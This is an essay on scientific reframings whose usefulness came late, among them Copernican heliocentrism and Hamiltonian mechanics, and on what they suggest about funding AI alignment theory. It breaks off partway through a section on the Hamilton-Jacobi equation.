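# Scientific reframings with delayed payoff, and what they imply for funding AI alignment theory

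## What a scientific reframing is and what it can enable

A scientific reframing replaces the basic concepts and questions used to study some phenomena with new ones. Copernicus did this when he put the sun in the earth's place at the centre of the planets, and William Rowan Hamilton did it when he rewrote Newton's mechanics in new variables. Some reframings change what scientists expect to observe, while others change no predictions. Scientists eventually found some of the second kind indispensable, in a few cases after many decades, but a funder could reasonably refuse to pay for a new description that seems to add nothing to the old one. People who fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, because much of the theory on offer has few uses so far.

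Philosophers call two theories empirically equivalent when they fit all the available observations equally well. Some use a stricter definition, such as Hunt (2020), who in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* requires the theories to agree on every physically possible measurement. The difference matters in practice because two theories can fit every observation so far and still predict different results for measurements that need a better telescope.

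Most philosophers hold that two theories with the same observable consequences can still differ over what exists or what the laws of nature are. Two opposing positions seem to support calling a reframing, on the strict notion, worthless. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) contrasts the majority view with that of the positivists, who held that a theory's observable consequences exhaust its content. John Norton reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. As Weatherall reports in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), Norton argues that empirically equivalent theories must share so much structure that they are best regarded as variants in notation. Weatherall's *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) treats it as an open question whether Lagrange offered a new theory or restated Newton's when he recast mechanics in the eighteenth century.

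Butterfield points out in *Between Laws and Models* that equivalent formulations of a theory can matter a great deal for method even when they agree on what the world contains. A funder can therefore leave open whether a reframing says anything new about the world, but needs to know what people can do with it that they could not do with the old version.

### Affordances, complements and lags

A few terms make that question easier to ask. A *frame* is a set of basic concepts and questions through which people describe a subject, so a *reframing* swaps one frame for another whether or not any prediction changes. An *affordance* is something a frame lets people do that they could not do before. Affordances come in four kinds:

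- Predicting: in 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the periodic table to state the properties of an unknown element, which a French chemist found in 1875 and named gallium.
- Calculating: Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating the water as a crowd of pendulums.
- Testing: eighteenth-century physicists who took light to be a stream of particles looked for the pressure it ought to exert on solid bodies.
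- Building: experimenters who pictured electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and so made the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

The examples of testing and building come from *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The water tank example comes from the book's 1969 postscript. Bernoulli needed no new law of nature for it. Christiaan Huygens had already solved the problem of a solid pendulum by imagining it as many small weights that come loose in mid-swing and carry on separately. Their common centre of gravity can rise only as far as it has fallen. Bernoulli treated the water in the same way. In a short interval, some water leaves the hole and the centre of gravity of all the water drops a little. If each particle then flies straight up as high as its speed will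 carry it, the common centre of gravity must rise by the same amount.

For a wide tank with the surface at height *h* above the hole, the escaping water has in effect descended by *h*. A particle moving at speed *v* can climb *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two heights equal gives *v* = √(2*gh*). Kuhn says the law behind this ("actual descent equals potential ascent") is nearly useless to someone who has only the words. Bernoulli's advance was to see that the law could be applied to a jet of water.

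The four kinds overlap (Mendeleev's prediction was also a test of the periodic table), but they are worth separating because a frame said to have "enabled nothing" has usually enabled some kinds and not others. For example, the fluid theory of electricity led straight to a new device but explained the facts badly. Its supporters could scarcely account for the known variety of electrical attractions and repulsions, and even Benjamin Franklin's improved version never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A critic in 1750 who judged the theory only by its predictions would have rated it poorly, even though it had led to new apparatus.

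Many frames give no affordance until a *complement* arrives, meaning the data, instrument, machine or second theory that the frame needs. The search for light pressure, for example, lacked an instrument. The force is so small that no eighteenth-century apparatus could separate it from the effects of warm air. Pyotr Lebedev measured it around 1900. By then physicists had abandoned the particle theory that had prompted the search, and they expected the pressure because James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves predicted it.

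The *lag* is the time between the statement of a frame and its first major affordance. Deciding what counts as "major" takes judgement, and the lag can vary a good deal with the kind of affordance chosen. Experimenters had the Leyden jar within about twenty years of Stephen Gray's discovery of electrical conduction in 1729. The lag would be much longer if measured to a full account of repulsion based on the fluid picture.

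### Neglected discoveries, basic research and new notation

Gregor Mendel's work on peas is the best-known example of science that went unrecognized for decades, but it is a poor example of a frame that only became useful later. Mendel crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled ones. The first generation of seeds was all round, and in the second he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, close to three to one. Once the paper appeared in 1866, anyone with a garden could have repeated the count in two summers.

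Botanists and biologists rarely cited Mendel's paper for 34 years, until Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak cited it in 1900, according to MendelWeb's introduction to *Hartl & Orel (1992)*. Mendel had ordered 40 reprints, a large number for the time, and posted them to leading botanists and biologists, according to ASCB's *The "Lost" Paper of Gregor Mendel*. His work did get some early attention. One historical article is titled *Eleven references to Mendel before 1900*, and historians have since found another reader, the botanist Johann Nepomuk Bayer, who doubted the whole idea of dominant and recessive traits.

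Historians disagree about why Mendel's paper was neglected, and on some accounts the case looks more like a reframing. Mendel's stated aim was "a generally valid law for the formation and development of hybrids" (quoted in Mueller-Wille 2018), which is narrower than a theory of heredity. Perhaps contemporaries correctly read the paper as sound, ordinary work on hybrids, and the reframing came in 1900, when biologists used the old numbers for a new purpose. Gunther Stent used the phrase "premature discovery" for a result that contemporaries cannot connect to what they already accept. On that view, Mendel lacked a complement after all. But his ratios could be tested from the start. This matters to a funder because money spent on getting the paper read might have shortened Mendel's 34-year wait, but it would not have helped physicists who had no instrument sensitive enough to detect the pressure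 of light.

Whether a frame has enabled new research is a separate question from whether that research has commercial use. The particle theory of light gave physicists an experiment to attempt, the search for light pressure, which was an affordance even though it promised no product. Measuring a known constant to one more decimal place may also earn no money, but it leaves the existing frame unchanged. Requiring that a frame has enabled something is therefore a weaker test than requiring that it has led to a commercial product.

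Changes of notation are harder to set apart. A workable test is whether the change alters what a person has to know or do in order to solve a problem. Writing a different letter for mass does not. Replacing Roman numerals with Arabic ones does, because it makes long division much easier, and Hunt's *Symmetry and Reformulation* counts Arabic numerals among the reformulations that improve understanding. A change can also alter what people take a thing to be without seeming to help them solve problems. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, where Franklin had one, and electricians argued about it for years. By Kuhn's account, they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and each side went on getting the same benefits from its own. As far as they could tell, the change of frame had no affordance.

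### Paradigms and "pre-paradigmatic" fields

Much of the argument about young fields uses Kuhn's vocabulary. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions" to the people in a field. Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's work on electricity are examples. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw scientists away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Once scientists share a paradigm, they can stop arguing about fundamentals and work on puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the model achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for a good solution.

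Before that point a field consists of competing schools. Before Newton, each writer on optics felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and chose whichever observations suited that purpose. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group started from attraction and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another group, which thought electricity was a fluid, started from conduction. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did the most to end the competition, because it persuaded people by accounting for a striking device they all knew about.

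Kuhn had doubts about this picture from the start. In the same preface, he concedes that the division into periods before and after a paradigm is "much too schematic", because each early school already follows something much like a paradigm. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, counted at least 22 senses of the word in the book. In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn distinguished two of them. A "disciplinary matrix" is everything the members of a field share, including its formulas, models, values and worked examples. An "exemplar" is one of those worked examples, such as the inclined plane or Bernoulli's tank. Kuhn also withdrew the claim that a field matures by getting its first paradigm. On his revised view, all schools have paradigms, and a field matures when it gets one that supports puzzle-solving.

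The term "pre-paradigmatic" is thus slightly misleading. It is defensible if it means that the members of a field do not yet share concepts, methods and standards for good work. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are), uses it in roughly this sense, and adds that people in the field broadly agree on which problems need a paradigm.

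Others in AI safety use the word "pre-paradigmatic" more loosely. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* attributes to Kuhn the view that all research in a pre-paradigmatic field is fact-gathering, done mostly at random. Kuhn claimed only that early fact-gathering is more nearly random than what comes later, and the early schools of optics still made significant contributions. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) objects to applying the label to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute what they do. Sharkey argues that the field took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, and that a field can be dissatisfied with an inherited paradigm and still have one. Sharkey also grants that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic, so the label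 seems to depend a good deal on where one draws the field's borders. An older text on the foundations of AI, *Introduction: Kuhnian paradigms in AI*, had already called Kuhn's terms "perhaps over-fashionable".

If people use "pre-paradigmatic" loosely to mean only "immature", they can excuse any shortage of results with it. Kuhn's history only partly supports this excuse, because the electricians found their paradigm through an achievement that rival schools could recognise.

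### AI alignment and two rules for funding it

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is part of AI safety, which on the simple definition examined in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical side of alignment work. It covers questions such as what it means for a machine to have a goal and when a machine would let people correct it. Much of the theory concerns systems more capable than any researchers can yet examine, so experiments settle less than they would in physics and theorists often have no working tool to show. The history of science appeals to them because some theories that were once in the same position turned out well. Some theorists have gone further into the philosophy of science. In essays on the forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann asks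 what should count as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to turn those reflections into enforceable rules, including preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before running it.

Funders of alignment theory can follow either of two rules. The *affordance-first criterion* is to fund research for what it lets people do now or soon. The *understanding-first criterion* is to fund research for how much it clarifies a subject, even with no use in sight. Interpretability researchers make the same distinction, which *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes as two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for intervention. Both rules are about which ideas to pursue, not which to accept as true. They often give the same answer, and Bernoulli's tank would have met both. They give different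 answers for work that makes a subject clearer to specialists but doesn't yet let them do anything new.

Both rules require further decisions from the funder. A funder who puts affordances first has to decide what counts as soon, and whether a calculation that only theorists can use counts for as much as a tool that engineers can run on a working system. A funder who puts understanding first has to decide how to tell whether a subject has become clearer, and philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Kareem Khalifa maintains that a good account of how people come to know scientific explanations covers everything of philosophical importance in understanding why something happens. Hunt replies that two equivalent formulations contain the same explanations but can still differ in the understanding they give, because they organise the information differently. A funder persuaded by Khalifa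 would want to see a new explanation, or a firmer grasp of an old one, before paying for a reframing, while one persuaded by Hunt could fund a reframing that only reorganises existing information.

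## Heliocentrism from Copernicus to Newton

In 1543 Copernicus published *De Revolutionibus Orbium Cœlestium, Libri VI*, a reframing that mostly reorganised what astronomers already knew. It put the Sun at rest near the centre of the planets, with the Earth moving around it. Tables based on the book predicted some planetary positions better than the old tables and some worse, and the Earth's motion raised physical problems that nobody could solve for more than a century. Whether a sensible patron in 1543 or 1600 should have backed the idea depends on what it let astronomers do and whether they had good reasons to prefer it before Kepler and Newton.

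### Ptolemy's circles and what Copernicus changed

A planet usually drifts eastward against the background stars, but from time to time it stops and moves westward for a while, which astronomers call retrograde motion. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, reproduced this motion with two circles. The planet travels around a smaller circle, the *epicycle*, while the centre of the epicycle travels around a larger one, the *deferent*, which has the Earth near its middle. On the inner part of the epicycle, the planet moves in the opposite direction to the epicycle itself, so it appears from the Earth to go backwards. It is also closest to the Earth then, which explains why it looks brighter. To match the planets' uneven speeds, Ptolemy added the *equant*, an off-centre point from which the centre of the epicycle would appear to move at a steady rate.

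The scheme needs two more rules, which *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (Timberlake, 2013) sets out for a simplified version. Mercury and Venus never stray far from the Sun, so the centres of their epicycles have to stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always move backwards around the time they are opposite the Sun in the sky, so the line from the centre of each epicycle to its planet has to stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. These rules in effect copy the Sun's yearly motion into each planet's mechanism, and Ptolemy's theory gives no reason for either of them.

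Copernicus got rid of the copies of the yearly motion by giving that motion to the Earth. Retrograde motion then appears whenever the Earth overtakes an outer planet or an inner planet overtakes the Earth. But he kept much of the old astronomy, including uniform circular motion. He thought the equant violated that principle, so he replaced it with small additional epicycles. For Mars, a calculation in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* shows that his device and Ptolemy's agree in longitude to about 4 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide). Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counts 18 circles in Copernicus's mechanisms for longitude, compared with 15 in Ptolemy's.

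### Distances from Ptolemy's own numbers

Ptolemy could measure the directions of the planets but not their distances. As *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) explains, he therefore knew only the ratio of each planet's epicycle to its deferent. If every deferent has a radius of 60 units, his epicycle for Venus has a radius of about 43.2 and his epicycle for Mars 39.5. Doubling both of Mars's circles would leave Mars in the same place in the sky, so the ratio doesn't determine how far away Mars is. Astronomers even disagreed about the order of the planets. Copernicus lists authorities who put Venus and Mercury above the Sun, others who put them below it, and one who put them on opposite sides of it. To get distances, astronomers had to add an assumption, for example that the planets' spheres fill the heavens without gaps.

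In Copernicus's frame, the same ratios give the planets' distances from the Sun. Venus's deferent is the Earth's orbit and its epicycle is Venus's own orbit, so Venus lies at 43.2/60 = 0.72 of the Earth's distance from the Sun. For Mars, the epicycle is the Earth's orbit and the deferent is Mars's own, so Mars lies at 60/39.5 = 1.52 times the Earth's distance. Scholz's *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022) lists the modern values, 0.723 and 1.523, alongside Ptolemy's figures.

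We can also work out the distance of Mars directly. Oppositions of Mars come about 780 days apart, so the Earth gains a full circle on Mars, as seen from the Sun, in that time. About 106 days after an opposition, on average, Mars is 90° from the Sun in the sky. By then the Earth has gained 106/780 of a circle, or about 49°. The Sun, the Earth and Mars now form a triangle with a right angle at the Earth and 49° at the Sun. The Earth's distance from the Sun divided by Mars's is therefore cos 49°, or about 0.66, which again puts Mars at 1.52 times the Earth's distance. If the Earth moves around the Sun, dates and angles are enough to determine the size of Mars's orbit relative to the Earth's.

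Copernicus regarded this as the main gain. In his preface, he compares earlier astronomers to someone who takes well-drawn hands, feet and a head from different pictures and produces "a monster rather than a man". In his own system, the order and sizes of the orbits were linked, so nobody could change one without disturbing the rest. The system let astronomers calculate the planets' distances immediately. However, they had no independent way to check those distances, which were no use to anyone who only wanted to predict the position of Mars.

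### The accuracy of the tables

Gingerich looked for the crisis that Kuhn described in Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus and could not find it. Kuhn called the state of the field a scandal, with complexity growing faster than accuracy, which would have made the need for a new frame obvious. Gingerich recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables and found that they used Ptolemy's plain theory, with one epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. He then used them to generate daily positions for three centuries, and the results closely matched those published by Johannes Stoeffler, the leading maker of such predictions in the early sixteenth century. Gingerich considers the story of astronomers piling epicycles on epicycles a myth, though many popular accounts, including *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, tell it.

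Gingerich also compared the old predictions with modern calculations of where the planets really were. Stoeffler's longitudes for Mars were wrong by as much as 5°, ten times the width of the full moon. Copernican predictions for Mars were still off by nearly 5° in 1625.

Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* reaches a conclusion more favourable to Copernicus, using the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Between 1564 and 1601 Tycho checked his own observations against predictions from both systems. Most of the Copernican predictions came from the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551. Copernicus's own tables were, according to the University of Cambridge's *Copernicus and Astronomical Tables*, neither complete nor very useful. The counts for longitude, leaving out ties, were:

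| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |

Inference concludes that sixteenth-century astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. Tycho observed in bursts, and 31 of the 59 comparisons for Mars date from two years, 1591 and 1593. For the latitudes of the three outer planets, Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 132 cases. In August 1593 both systems failed badly on Mars, with the Ptolemaic prediction more than 5° too far east and the Copernican one more than 4° too far west. According to Gingerich, this failure returned every 32 years and had apparently gone unnoticed for centuries. The notebooks were also not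 published until the twentieth century, so they could have persuaded few Copernicans.

Ptolemaic and Copernican geometry can produce nearly the same apparent positions, so the improvement in Copernican longitudes probably came more from updated numbers than from the moving Earth. An astronomer could have updated Ptolemy's numbers too. A patron who compared the tables would have learned which to buy, but little about which frame to support.

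### Falling bodies, missing parallax and Tycho's rival system

Ptolemy had argued that if the Earth spun, clouds would always drift west and a dropped object would not land directly below its starting point, because the ground would move as it fell. Copernicus replied that the air and everything earthy share the Earth's rotation, so a falling stone has a circular motion as well as a straight one. This is close to the modern answer, but Copernicus had no mechanics to derive it from. He argued instead that rotation is natural to the Earth and therefore disturbs nothing.

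Aristotle's physics explained a good deal. Heavy things fell because they moved naturally towards the centre of the universe, and the Earth was at rest because it was already there. *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) points out that accepting Copernicus meant reopening a class of problems that physicists thought they had solved. Tycho asked what could move the Earth, which he called a "hulking, lazy body".

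Another difficulty was that nobody could see annual parallax, the slight shift in the stars' apparent positions over the year that should occur if the Earth moves around a large orbit. Copernicus answered, correctly, that the stars must be enormously far away. Even the nearest stars have a parallax of less than a sixtieth of an arcminute, far too small to see with the naked eye.

But Tycho had a strong reply, which Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* describes. To the naked eye, stars seem to have a measurable width. A star's shift over half a year equals the angle that the Earth's orbit would span seen from the star. If that angle is too small to detect, the orbit looks no wider from the star than the star looks from the Earth, so the star must be at least about as wide as the whole orbit. Tycho found this absurd. One Copernican, Christoph Rothmann, could only answer that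 no universe is too large for an infinite creator. In fact, the apparent width of a star is an effect of light waves passing through a small opening, which George Airy first explained fully in the 1830s.

In 1588 Tycho proposed a system in which the Sun and Moon circle a motionless Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. The relative positions of all these bodies except the Moon are the same as in Copernicus's system, so the triangle for Mars gives the same 1.52. Tycho thus kept the main benefit of the new frame and avoided the objections to a moving Earth. Galileo's observation in 1610 that Venus has phases like the Moon's was evidence that Venus circles the Sun, but it does so in Tycho's system too. Scientific American reports that no more than a dozen serious astronomers had given up an unmoving Earth by 1600. The majority view was quite reasonable on the evidence then available.

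### Were the early Copernicans lucky?

Many historians and philosophers conclude that the first Copernicans were right by luck. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, calls this the epistemic luck thesis, which holds that Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo lacked adequate grounds for their true belief, at least until 1600. Pierre Duhem argued for it in 1908, claiming that logic was on the side of people like Andreas Osiander, the theologian whose unsigned foreword to Copernicus's book said that its hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable". Kuhn made a similar argument in 1957. He noted that every argument Copernicus gave concerns something a Ptolemaic astronomer could also explain, and that the appeal to harmony could persuade only a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers".

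Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar defended the early Copernicans in 1975. They agreed that with enough adjustment either Ptolemy's theory or Copernicus's could fit everything known. But they argued that a fact supports a theory much more strongly if nobody had to adjust the theory to fit it, and that Copernicus had several such facts. Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that Copernicus knew about retrograde motion and plainly set out to explain it, so by Lakatos and Zahar's own test it should not count. He allowed that the relative lengths of the planets' retrograde motions might pass the test. He also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho.

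Crupi revives the defence by dropping the question of what Copernicus had in mind. For Crupi, an observable fact F strongly supports a theory T when three conditions hold:

- (a) there are other observable facts E such that F follows from T and E together;
- (b) F does not follow from T alone;
- (c) E and F are logically independent.

The idea resembles cross-validation in statistics, where a researcher fits a model to one part of the data and tests it on another. Crupi applies the conditions to the core of each theory, before anyone has filled in the details. In the Copernican core, the Sun is at rest and the Earth and the other planets circle it, taking longer the further out they are. The geocentric core has a stationary Earth, with the Sun and planets circling it in some combination of a few circular motions.

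Crupi lists nine facts that pass the test for Copernicus and fail it for Ptolemy. One is that Venus and Mercury never appear opposite the Sun. For Venus, E is the observation that it passes the Sun about every 292 days on average. A planet outside the Earth's orbit passes the Sun less than once a year, because the Earth has to complete a full orbit and then catch up with the planet. Venus must therefore be inside the Earth's orbit, so the Earth can never come between it and the Sun. The heliocentric core alone does not imply this, because it does not specify which planets are inside the Earth's orbit, so all three conditions hold. The geocentric core allows Venus to appear anywhere relative to the Sun. Ptolemy's full theory rules out opposition, but only because it includes the rule tying Venus's epicycle to the Sun. The fact then follows from the theory without E, so condition (b) fails.

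Another of the nine is that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always appear to move backwards at opposition. Here E is the observation that each of them is sometimes at a right angle to the Sun. An inner planet never is, so these three must orbit outside the Earth's orbit. The Earth moves faster on its smaller orbit and overtakes each of them at opposition, when it passes between the planet and the Sun, so the planet must seem to move backwards then. Ptolemy again needed a special rule to get this result.

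Crupi's weakest step is to treat Tycho's system as a version of the geocentric core, on the grounds that the planets' paths around the Earth are the same as Ptolemy's. If Tycho's core is instead stated as "the planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles the Earth", both derivations work just as they do for Copernicus, because they depend only on relative positions. The nine facts seem to give strong support to the claim that the planets circle the Sun, and none to the claim that the Earth moves. Crupi does quote a 1614 letter in which Galileo says that Tycho's system keeps Ptolemy's worst difficulties, but Galileo doesn't name them in the quoted passage.

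The more limited conclusion still counts against the luck thesis. An astronomer in 1600 had good reason to pursue a frame in which the planets circle the Sun, even without enough evidence to accept that the Earth moves. Kepler had noticed the reason by 1596, which was that a Copernican could go beyond deriving true conclusions and "infer one phenomenon from another". He was answering the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius, who had said that an ingenious person can always derive true conclusions from false premises.

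### Tycho's data, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's dynamics

Copernicus lacked a large body of accurate observations to complement his theory. Tycho supplied them from a lavishly funded observatory, although he rejected the idea that the Earth moves. Kepler, who became his assistant, used the data to work out the orbit of Mars.

Kepler began with a circular orbit for Mars, an off-centre Sun and an equant. According to *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*, this model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within 2.2 arcminutes, about as accurate as the observations, but it gave the wrong distances. The best fit to the directions put the centre of the orbit 0.61 of the way from the Sun to the equant, whereas triangles between the Sun, the Earth and Mars put it about halfway. When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, some directions were off by 8 arcminutes.

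An error of 8 arcminutes is about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and nearly forty times smaller than the worst errors in the tables then in use. If Kepler had been working with older data, he could have ignored it, but he trusted Tycho's observations and gave up the circle. In 1609 he announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These laws would have been very hard to find from an Earth-centred description, in which the path of Mars is a series of loops. Kepler's belief that the Sun was the source of the force that moves the planets also mattered, because it made distances from the Sun worth measuring.

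Kepler's heliocentric Rudolphine Tables of 1627 gave practical astronomers the accuracy they wanted, although Singham notes that the tables were difficult to use. They still did not settle whether the Earth moves, because an astronomer could redraw Kepler's ellipses in Tycho's system, with the Sun carrying them around the Earth.

In 1687, Isaac Newton's dynamics gave astronomers a reason to prefer the Copernican system to Tycho's. On Newton's laws, a body needs no push to keep moving, which answers Tycho's question about the heavy Earth and explains why a falling stone keeps up with the ground. Gravity towards the Sun produces Kepler's ellipses, and a massive Sun cannot circle a much lighter Earth. The physicist Michael Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he finds it compelling that one set of ideas covers the planets, projectiles on Earth and the tides. Timberlake adds that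 astronomers accepted the Copernican system in the eighteenth century even though they could not yet detect parallax. Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. At about the same time, Ferdinand Reich detected the small sideways drift of falling bodies caused by the Earth's rotation.

Copernicus's theory gave the relative distances of the planets as soon as it was published in 1543. Kepler's ellipse followed after 66 years, good tables after 84, and a physics that required the Earth to move after 144. Anyone waiting for stellar parallax would have waited 295 years. A patron in 1600 who wanted quick results from Copernicus's idea could reasonably have paid for better observations, which would have been valuable even if Tycho had been right that the Earth stood still.

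### Why did Aristarchus have so little influence?

In the third century BC, about 1,800 years before Copernicus, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth circles the Sun. As far as most historians can tell, few people took up the idea. Crupi recognises that this is a problem for the view that the early Copernicans had good reasons. Greek astronomers already knew all nine of his facts. If those facts made heliocentrism the better theory in 1543, they should also have made it the better theory in Aristarchus's time, and competent astronomers should have adopted it then.

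Crupi's preferred answer is that some of them did. The historian Lucio Russo argues that heliocentrism had serious followers for over a century, including Seleucus and Hipparchus, and that the relevant works are lost. Part of the evidence is a passage in which the Roman writer Seneca reports that some people thought the planets only appear to stop and turn back, as a ship under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that Russo is well outside the mainstream and that each piece of evidence is circumstantial. If Russo is right, it is also harder to explain why Ptolemy went back to a stationary Earth, although a long break in Alexandrian astronomy might be the reason. An ancient astronomer who had the full theory could also have calculated the sizes of the orbits, and Ptolemy should have reported that result, as *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* observes of one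 such case.

Christián Carman argues instead that "the first Copernican was Copernicus" and that Aristarchus proposed a different theory. If Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves without working out what this implied for each planet, he may never have found the links between facts that impressed Kepler.

The puzzle also assumes, questionably, that the nine facts made heliocentrism the better theory overall. The missing parallax and the behaviour of falling bodies counted against a moving Earth in both periods. A Greek astronomer could have seen every link between the nine facts and still reasonably rejected the theory. The facts were a reason to keep working on it, but that work required a detailed version of the theory. Gingerich credits the printed edition of Copernicus's book with saving his ideas from oblivion. The book contained a worked-out model for every planet, which Reinhold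 could turn into tables, Tycho could test and Kepler could correct. No work by Aristarchus setting out his heliocentric theory survives.

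## Theories with the same predictions: Hamilton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity

The version of mechanics that Hamilton published in 1834 and 1835 gives exactly the same motion as Newton's for any system that both describe. No instrument could therefore decide between them, whereas measurements of stellar parallax eventually settled the dispute over whether the Earth moves. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein also ended up with theories that had the same predictions, although they disagreed about what space and time are. A funder who paid only for new predictions would have turned down Hamilton and had no reason to prefer Einstein to Lorentz.

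### A weight on a spring

The simplest system to compare is a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, which physicists call a harmonic oscillator. When the weight is a distance *x* from its resting point, the spring pulls it back with a force *kx*. Newton's law says that mass times acceleration equals force:

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

If someone pulls the weight out to a distance *A* and lets go, the solution is *x* = *A* cos *ωt*, where *ω* = √(*k*/*m*). With a mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, *ω* is 2 per second and the weight returns to where it was released every 3.14 seconds.

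Joseph-Louis Lagrange had already found a way to start from energies instead of forces. The Lagrangian *L* is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, here ½*mv*² − ½*kx*², where *v* is the velocity. Adding up *L* over the whole motion gives a number called the action. The weight follows the path for which a very small change in the path leaves the action the same. This condition gives d(*mv*)/d*t* = −*kx*, which is Newton's equation again.

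Hamilton replaced the velocity with the momentum *p* = *mv*, and *L* with a function *H* = *pv* − *L*. For the spring, *H* is the total energy, *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*². The motion then follows from two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* = *p*/*m*

d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x* = −*kx*

In the first equation, *p* is *m* times the velocity. Putting that into the second gives Newton's equation, so the weight still comes back every 3.14 seconds.

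The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. Butterfield (2002), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi Theory as a Classical Root of Quantum Theory*, stresses that the formula for the momentum must be solvable for the velocity. Friction is also awkward in Hamilton's form, though Newton's handles it by adding one more force. An engineer in 1835 who ignored Hamilton would have lost no predictions and might have found it easier to analyze brakes.

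### From Poisson brackets to quantum mechanics

Hamilton's form contains an operation that has no obvious counterpart in Newton's. For any two quantities *f* and *g* that depend on *x* and *p*, the Poisson bracket is

[*f*, *g*] = (∂*f*/∂*x*)(∂*g*/∂*p*) − (∂*f*/∂*p*)(∂*g*/∂*x*)

The bracket of *x* with *p* is 1, and the rate of change of any such quantity is its bracket with *H*. For the spring, [*x*, *H*] is *p*/*m*, as before.

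In 1925 Werner Heisenberg proposed a mechanics for atoms in which position and momentum are each an array of numbers instead of a single number. Each array has one entry for every pair of atomic states, and multiplying two arrays in a different order gives a different answer. In *The Fundamental Equations of Quantum Mechanics*, Dirac (1925) found that for large quantum numbers, where the new theory has to agree with classical mechanics, the difference *xy* − *yx* becomes *ih*/2π times the Poisson bracket of *x* and *y*. Here *i* is the square root of −1 and *h* is Planck's constant. Dirac thought of the connection on a long Sunday walk, according to LibreTexts' *Interlude a Bit of History of Quantum Mechanics*.

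Dirac then assumed that the rule holds for all quantum numbers. Since the bracket of *x* and *p* is 1, this gives

*xp* − *px* = *ih*/2π

Hamilton's equations carry over almost unchanged. For the spring, *xH* − *Hx* equals *ih*/2π times *p*/*m*, so the rate of change of *x* is still *p*/*m*. But because *xp* and *px* differ, the energy of a spring that swings *ν* times a second can only be ½*hν*, 1½*hν*, 2½*hν* and so on.

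Dirac offered a better reason to trust the rule everywhere than its agreement in the limit. Poisson brackets and differences of products obey the same algebraic laws, for example [*xy*, *z*] = [*x*, *z*]*y* + *x*[*y*, *z*], so any contradiction in the new algebra would have a counterpart in the old. A physicist who thought only in forces and accelerations would have had no classical expression to match with *xy* − *yx*.

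### From the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to a wave equation

Erwin Schrödinger used a different part of Hamilton's work. Hamilton had shown that the action, taken as a function *W* of the end point and the time, obeys a single equation, which we now call the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. For a particle with potential energy *V* it reads

∂*W*/∂*t* + (1/2*m*)[(∂*W*/∂*x*)² + (∂*W*/∂*y*)² + (∂*W*/∂*z*)²] + *V* = 0

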